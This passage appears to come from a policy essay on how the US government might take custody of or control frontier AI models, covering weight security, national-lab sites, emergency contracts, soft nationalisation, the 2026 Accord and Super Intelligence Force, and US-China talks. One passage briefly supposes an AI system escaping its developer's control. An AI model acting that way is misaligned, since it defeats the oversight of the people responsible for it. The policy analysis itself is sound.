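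The European Commission therefore has a clearer legal right to test an American company's public models than the US government does. But the Commission can't halt a training run in California or stop a company there from using its own model to do research, and the EU AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for defence or national security. A European recall would therefore have little effect on a company that kept a superintelligence to itself or built it for the Pentagon.

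### Custody before a crisis

The easiest way to prepare for government control of a model's weights is to make them hard to steal wherever they are. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If a government later took custody of the model, it would inherit these protections.

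A government can also choose the site early. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its own properties for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and the Idaho National Laboratory. Private companies would build and run the centres, but the department could write security terms into the leases, such as vetted builders, inspected hardware and space for government guards. If a company did its most sensitive training at such a site from the start, the government would not have to move anything in an emergency. The main objection is the cost of security that the site may never need. The government could recover some of that cost by renting the site out for ordinary work until the extra security is needed.

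US national laboratories have already run a private company's model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories. Arrangements like this put a copy of the weights on a government machine and give cleared staff practice handling it. But the copy soon goes out of date, and the company still has the original weights and employs the people who can improve them.

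The largest government programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. It links the supercomputers and scientific data of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories so researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. In December, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

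Within the Genesis Mission, the government decides what the machines work on, but it doesn't have custody of its partners' best models or the right to take custody of them. The laboratories' computers are also small by industry standards. The Department of Energy plans to put 100,000 Nvidia chips in a machine called Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, about as many as xAI's first Memphis cluster had in 2024, though the new chips are faster. The Mission's greater value may be that it trains government scientists to work with advanced AI and gives them regular contact with the companies that build it.

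### Terms agreed in advance

The US government already has contracts that let it direct private assets in an emergency. Since the 1950s, American airlines have pledged aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in return for a share of the military's peacetime business. The Defense Department can call up the aircraft in stages and direct their missions, while the airlines still own them and supply the crews. It has done so three times, for the Gulf crisis in 1990, the Iraq war in 2003 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021.

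A similar contract with an AI developer could name the trigger, such as a confirmed theft of weights or a model that passes an agreed threshold, and the officials who can declare that it has happened. It could reserve a share of the company's compute, require security clearances for some staff in advance, and specify which uses the government can and can't order. It could also fix the price and an end date. Both sides could practise the handover every year, as officers practise for nuclear war. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over permitted uses while Claude was already in service, which is a good reason to settle such terms early.

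A company that doesn't need the government's money can refuse to sign a contract. But officials could offer things that money can't easily buy, such as protection from foreign spies, federal land and faster connections to the power grid. A company that signs could still break the contract, and a court would probably award the government damages months after the emergency.

The government could also increase its control gradually, which some researchers call soft nationalisation. They expect officials to combine several levers depending on how worried they are, and to take over a company completely only as a last resort. The table gives examples of how officials could use each lever to increase control.

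| Lever | Light | Heavier | Close to nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Regular reports | Officials stationed at the company | Government approval of major decisions |
| Development | Notice of large training runs | Safety conditions on each run | State choice of which runs go ahead |
| Customers | A list of major buyers | Vetting of buyers | State choice of who gets access |
| Staff | Background checks | Limits on working for foreign rivals | Compulsory work for the government |
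| Security | Minimum cybersecurity rules | Classification of key research | Government custody of the weights |
| Ownership | Special taxes | A minority stake | Full ownership |

Supporters of soft nationalisation argue that seizing companies worth trillions of dollars would cause too many legal and economic problems. Sceptics reply that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find ways around them. Both could be right about different periods, since officials may spend several years on the lighter steps before anything frightens them that much. A government that later took over completely would still need the reports, vetted staff and secure computers from those earlier steps.

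Unlike a sudden seizure, the gradual approach could also let a president reach the last column without Congress ever voting on the steps as a whole, because each step is small. To prevent this, Congress could specify in advance who must approve each step and when that approval expires.

### The Accord and the Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions about safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The Accord could lead to common auditing methods, and a company that turned its auditors away would have to explain itself in public. But the Accord is voluntary, and no official can use it to enter a laboratory, halt a training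 run or fine a company. The Associated Press described it as effectively letting the industry police itself (reprinted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role.

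Under its reported charter, the Force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also consider how agencies could respond better with their existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models. But he also told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". His remarks make a duty to report incidents seem more likely than a power to block training.

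The Force can't create either one without a law from Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force has no lasting strategy backed by Congress. But it could do much of the preparation for an emergency without new legislation. Its members include senior officials from defence, intelligence and consumer protection, so it could settle which agency takes the lead, design a chain of command, keep a list of experts who already have security clearances, and rehearse a takeover. If it did none of this, the President would still have his current legal powers, but nobody would have practised using them.

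### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping have started to talk about AI, but neither has given the other any power to check what his side is doing. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. In Shenzhen in November, the two leaders reportedly agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but they added no means of checking this.

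A hotline would be most useful during a late intervention, when Chinese officials might see soldiers arriving at a developer's site as the start of a race to superintelligence. An American official could use it to explain that the soldiers were responding to a theft or to a system that had escaped its developer's control. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe this without evidence. The two governments could decide beforehand what evidence to share, such as proof that a data centre had shut down, and practise sharing it. Amodei has praised the hotline and wants more coordination with China on safety, but he would also keep the American restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

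### Capture, delay and unchecked officials

Large companies may end up writing the rules that are supposed to restrain them. PPC Land (2026) reported that the review period in Trump's June order shrank from 90 days to 30 after companies and investors, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, objected. Sacks is now an outside participant in the Force. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further, but according to Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws.

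Amodei replies that his rules would apply only to frontier companies, so a small competitor would not have to pay to comply. This helps until the competitor gets close to the frontier, when it would face the full cost of compliance at once. Giving independent evaluators real power is a better safeguard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed outside evaluation in June 2026, but OpenAI's plan would not have let an evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one.

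Anthropic took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as its model. That agency has its own history of regulatory capture. It let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators would need enough experts of their own to avoid relying on AI companies in the same way.

Others worry that rules would help China catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company with a six-month lead did nothing during two 90-day waits, a Chinese rival that never waited could catch up. That is the worst case, since the company would continue other work during the waits. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. Companies would also use some of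 the delay to improve security, since a six-month lead is worth very little if a rival can steal the model weights.

The government can also prepare to slow AI development without deciding to do it. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue for steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Better measurement and security meet that standard, but a compulsory wait doesn't, because it would delay a company every time it trained a much better model.

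Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the weakest point in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei, despite writing at length about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that reviews before release would slow innovation and invite political capture. It points to China's registry of algorithms, which began as a light requirement in 2022 and expanded within a year.

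These are good reasons to limit a blocking power, but if the government has no such power, officials may improvise, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did with Fable 5. An article in War on the Rocks argues for a structured process even when the evidence of danger is valid. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants any block on a model to be temporary and reversible. Congress could also require officials to give written reasons, let the company appeal to a judge within days, and have a different agency review the evidence. A regulator bound by these rules would have less freedom to punish a company than Lutnick had.

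A government would need the same powers to inspect and stop projects under Amodei's plan as under a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of a ban object that the plan would still let companies build superintelligence, only more slowly, as Common Dreams reported.
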